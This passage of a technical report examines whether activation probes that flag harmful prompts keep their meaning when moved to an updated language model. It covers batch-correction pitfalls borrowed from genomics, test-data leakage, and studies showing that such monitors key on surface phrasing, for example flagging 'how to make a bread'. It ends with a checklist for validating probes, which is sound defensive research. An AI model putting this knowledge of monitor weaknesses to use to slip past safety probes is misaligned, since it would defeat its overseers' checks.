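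Neuroimaging has a way to convert one kind of vector into the other. Sadeghi and Becker cite a 2014 paper in which Haufe and colleagues multiply a brain decoder's weights by the covariance of the data to recover the pattern of activity behind them. In this report's first example, multiplying the adjusted probe, (0.25, 1), by the within-class variances, 4 and 1, gives the mean difference, (1, 1). For a brain scan, the recovered pattern describes how activity differs between two conditions, but not what would happen if someone imposed it on the brain.

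## When correction removes a signal or invents one

A correction can erase a real difference between groups or create a false one, and good predictions from the corrected data don't rule out either error. Both errors become likely when batch and group are even partly confounded.

### Different mixes of texts

In the running example, benign scores average 0 and harmful scores average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. Suppose an engineer has stored the old model's scores for a set of prompts, half of them harmful, so the stored scores average 1. The new model's scores come from recent traffic, where 10% of prompts are harmful, so they average 0.2. Even if the model hasn't changed, matching the means adds 0.8 to every new score. With the threshold at 1, the false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 42%, and the share of flagged prompts that are harmful falls from 37% to 20%.

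A more thorough correction doesn't help. Matching the spread as well, as ComBat does, also gives a false-alarm rate of 42%, because the threshold happens to equal the old average. Quantile normalization makes the new model flag 50% of prompts, the same share as the old one, which raises the false-alarm rate to 45%.

Matching the means also shrinks the gap between harmful and benign scores in the pooled data. With equal numbers of prompts from each set, harmful scores now average 2.13 and benign scores 0.51, so the gap falls from 2 to 1.62. If one set had been entirely harmful and the other entirely benign, the gap would have disappeared.

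Running the same texts through both models avoids all of this, because an unchanged model then needs a shift of exactly zero.

### Keeping the group difference

Biologists often can't measure the same samples twice, so they give ComBat each sample's group as a covariate so that it preserves the differences between groups. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, show that this can make groups look different when they aren't.

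They took an example from the ComBat software's documentation, replaced the gene readings with random numbers, and followed the instructions. No gene truly differed between the groups, but the test statistics were too large.

A second simulation makes the cause easier to see. It had two groups and two batches, with the groups in a ratio of 1:5 in one batch and 5:1 in the other. Only comparisons within a batch can separate the effect of the group from that of the batch. If a batch contains a samples from one group and b from the other, its effective sample size for this comparison is

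1/(1/a + 1/b)

With 12 samples in total, each batch contributes an effective sample size of 1/(1/1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.83, for a total of 1.67. But someone who treats the corrected data as free of batch effects will compare six samples with six and calculate an effective size of 1/(1/6 + 1/6) = 3, which overstates the evidence by a factor of 1.8. In a large experiment, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 14%, and a nominal rate of 0.1% would become about 1.4%.

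Collecting more samples in the same proportions doesn't help, because it doesn't change the factor of 1.8. Nygaard and colleagues found the problem with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples. They describe the errors in the estimated batch effects as a new batch effect that replaces the old one. A probe trained on thousands of corrected coordinates could learn to identify the batch from those errors, and in this design the batch alone predicts the label correctly five times out of six.

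The consequences in real data can be large. One experiment compared Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis, with a generic version, and several batches contained only one of the two. Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that 2,011 genes appeared to differ when they used ComBat with treatment as a covariate, but only 11 did when they left the data uncorrected and included batch in the final statistical model.

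Their second example, from the original ComBat paper, is less convincing. The count fell from 1,003 to 377, but the groups were fairly well balanced across batches. By the formula above, the imbalance inflated the evidence by only 6%, so most of the drop probably has another cause, such as ComBat's rescaling of the spreads.

The best remedy is a balanced design, which researchers can get with language models by running the same texts through each one. If a balanced design is impossible, Nygaard and colleagues recommend accounting for the batch in the final analysis. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls this one-step correction, as opposed to removing batch effects from the data first and analysing it afterwards.

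### Mixing batches and preserving biology

Single-cell biologists face these errors on a large scale because they combine measurements from many laboratories into atlases of an organ or tissue. Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, compared 16 correction methods on 13 tasks with more than 1.2 million cells. They used 14 measures, some for how well cells from different batches mix and the rest for how well known biological differences survive. The overall score weights mixing at 40% and biology at 60%.

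Neither score is enough alone. A method could mix the batches perfectly by giving every cell the same values, but that would destroy all the biology. Doing nothing would preserve the biology and leave the batches apart. On the harder tasks, Luecken and colleagues found a trade-off between the scores. For example, the lung datasets came from different locations, and the cells that line blood vessels do different jobs in the airways than in the tissue where gas exchange takes place. Two methods merged these cells across locations, which improved the mixing but hid a real difference. Another method, Scanorama, kept them apart.

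Rescaling the data beforehand improved mixing in 79% of comparisons but reduced the preserved biology in 72%. Methods given cell-type labels preserved the most biology overall, but one of them, scGen, tended to remove differences that the labels didn't cover.

The 40/60 weighting is a judgment call, though researchers still use it. *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers*, for example, uses it and scales each measure from 0 for the worst method tested to 1 for the best, so adding or dropping a method can change every method's total.

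A method can do well on such a benchmark and still invent structure. Antonsson and Melsted (2025), in *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses*, measured how much eight popular methods altered the data and found that seven, including ComBat, introduced artefacts. scVI was one of the worst, although it had been among the best in the earlier benchmark. Both results may be right, since a method can keep cell types apart while moving individual cells much further than the batch effect justifies.

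The equivalent scores for language models would be how easily a classifier can tell which model a corrected activation came from, and how much of its performance the probe keeps. These must be measured separately, because in Alpman and Altun's tests the maps that best reproduced the old model's activations produced worse probes. An engineer can also check for artefacts by correcting a model against itself, using two different samples of texts. No correction is needed in that case, so any large shift, like the 0.8 in the first example, comes from the procedure.

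Normalizing activations can also remove an unwanted signal on purpose. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tested this in a single model with a probe trained without labels. Each film review appeared in two versions, one calling it positive and the other negative, and the probe had to identify the true version. When the researchers added one of two random words to every prompt, the probe tended to detect the word instead, and its accuracy was only 53%. They then grouped the activations into clusters and standardized each cluster separately, much as ComBat treats batches but without pooling information across features. Accuracy rose to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained with labels.

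They protected the truth signal by clustering on the average of each pair, which contains both the true version and the false one. This protection can fail if the clusters happen to separate good reviews from bad ones. Every "positive" version in the cluster of good reviews would then be true, and subtracting that cluster's average would remove the truth signal too.

### Leakage from the test data

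A correction can also inflate test results if it uses information from the test data. This is called leakage, and it happens easily with harmonization because researchers often correct the whole dataset before they split off a test set.

The worst corrections use the test labels. Normalizing each class separately worked well for gene data, but it would invalidate a test of a probe. Suppose an update has destroyed all information about harm, so benign and harmful scores both average 0 on the new model. Shifting the benign scores to their old average of 0 and the harmful scores to their old average of 2 would give an AUROC of 0.92, with all of the separation coming from the labels.

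Paired maps can leak even when they use no labels. If an engineer fits an unrestricted linear map on a small set of test prompts, the frozen probe can recover its old scores regardless of what the new model represents. Huang and colleagues' main steering test has the same weakness.

A test set can also hide this problem if it has the same mix of classes as the old data. If both are half harmful, matching their means does no damage in the test. But live traffic is mostly benign, so matching its mean to that of the old data causes the false alarms described above.

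The remedy is to split the data first and estimate the correction without the test texts, as the combatlearn package does.

Checks designed to catch shortcuts can miss leaks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, found two leaks in their own earlier experiments. Some prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and the same requests appeared in both the training and test data. A paraphrasing check had shown a loss of only 0.7 percentage points, but the paraphrases kept the item numbers.

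In a new study, they fixed the numbering, kept all copies of a request on one side of the split, and trained new probes to predict from the prompt whether the model's reply would be unsafe. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests alone. The study also changed the probes, prompt format and labels, so it doesn't show how much the leaks had raised the earlier scores.

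### Why good transfer does not prove shared meaning

A classifier that uses only the text of a prompt would have 100% retention between any two models, because the text is the same for both. A probe that detects trigger words can have almost the same retention if both models represent those words similarly. High retention therefore can't show that a probe detects harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes for malicious prompts mostly detect superficial patterns. They trained probes on harmless instructions from one dataset and malicious questions from another. Dataset and harmfulness were completely confounded, like year and ancestry in the gene study, so any difference between the datasets could serve as a sign of harm. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A simple classifier based on words and short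 phrases reached 84% to 100%.

In the most telling experiment, GPT-4o made malicious prompts harmless but kept their form, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts to remove the instructional phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so their classifications depended heavily on phrasing. When asked directly, the models themselves correctly classified at least 96% of the original prompts, harmful or not, so the failure seems to lie in what the probes learned.

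Wang and colleagues also report that the probes detected only 0% to 43% of malicious prompts from two unfamiliar datasets. This is weaker evidence because they measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, which can be low even when the probes still score malicious prompts higher than benign ones.

Later work suggests that this is part of the explanation. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one left out of training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench was 0.81, while the probes in *False Sense of Security* had caught at most 29% of HarmBench prompts on the instruction-tuned version of the model. *When Benchmarks Lie* introduced this kind of test for malicious prompts. According to David and Fomin, it found that AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower than on familiar datasets, which is a substantial but partial loss.

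David and Fomin also tried to improve the probes by following each prompt with an instruction to classify it. On Llama, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points with the labels "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 points with the meaningless labels "A" and "B". They conclude that the improvement doesn't come from trigger words in the instruction. But the original prompts still contain trigger words, and David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect true harmfulness.

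Removing the telltale words seems a more direct test, but the results can be hard to interpret. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A probe left with no information would score about 0.5, so the edit must have introduced or exposed a difference between the classes.

*ObserverBench* (2026) discarded a safety test because a text classifier also solved it, and removing the directions for words removed the target signal by construction. When words and labels coincide completely, removing the word directions cannot show whether the model represents anything more than the words. A better test uses pairs of prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent, or the same requested action with and without permission.

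Other evidence shows that probes can detect more than words. Li and colleagues tested frozen probes for harmful prompts against labels from an outside source. The probes scored 0.87 to 0.89, and a text classifier scored 0.61. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes got 60% to 62% fully right, compared with 36% to 39% for three text-only classifiers. The misleading wording lowered the probes' scores too, since they had got 93% to 94% on ordinary requests.

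Transfer alone establishes little about what a probe detects. On OR-Bench, Tsatsos's Llama probe scored 0.67 on the base model, barely above the text classifier's 0.64, and did slightly better on both successors. The probe clearly transferred, but on those prompts it may have been detecting little that a text classifier couldn't. Even a probe that detects the right property can be wrong about the new model if the correct labels differ between models, as they do for sycophancy.

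### A test procedure

An engineer can run seven checks before claiming that a probe keeps its meaning on a new model. The first six need only prompts, some labels and access to both models' activations.

1. Train a text-only classifier on the probe's training prompts, and test both on the same new prompts. If the classifier does as well as the probe, good transfer may only show that both models represent the same words. A clear advantage for the probe, especially on pairs with shared vocabulary, shows that the activations add something.

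2. Refit the probe on the new model with labels. If only the refitted probe works, the transfer failed. If both fail, either a linear probe can no longer read the property or there were too few labels.

3. If the transfer uses a paired map, shuffle the anchor pairs and fit it again. The probe should then fail, as it did in Duan's control. If it still works, its success didn't depend on matching the texts correctly, and leakage is one possible reason. For ComBat, which ignores the pairing, the engineer should correct the old model against itself instead.

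4. Transfer probes for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt is longer than average. If they retain much less than the harm probe, something about harm itself may be unusually stable. Similar retention suggests that the two models are alike in general. If only the harm probe gets worse, the update has probably changed how the model represents harm. A variant catches repeated prompts: give each distinct prompt a random label, use the same label for every copy, and train a new probe. It should score about 0.5 on the test set, and a clearly higher score suggests that copies or close variants of the training prompts are in there.

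5. Test on texts from a source that played no part in training the probe or fitting the correction. If the probe gets worse by the same amount on both models, the new texts are the problem. If it gets worse only on the new model, the transfer is.

6. Check the threshold on fresh benign prompts like those the monitor will see in use. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, 1,000 prompts should produce about 10 alarms, and anything from 4 to 17 is consistent with chance. A count well outside that range means that the threshold needs resetting.

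7. If the claim is that the direction still influences behaviour, steer the new model with it. Compare the effect with that of the new model's own direction and of a random direction that disrupts unrelated text equally. An effect no larger than the random one gives no evidence of causal meaning, however well the probe detects the property. A larger effect shows that the direction does influence the behaviour. It says less about which prompts depend on that direction, because methods for measuring this can disagree. Li and colleagues compared three, and one of them had almost no correlation with the other two in any of the four model families.
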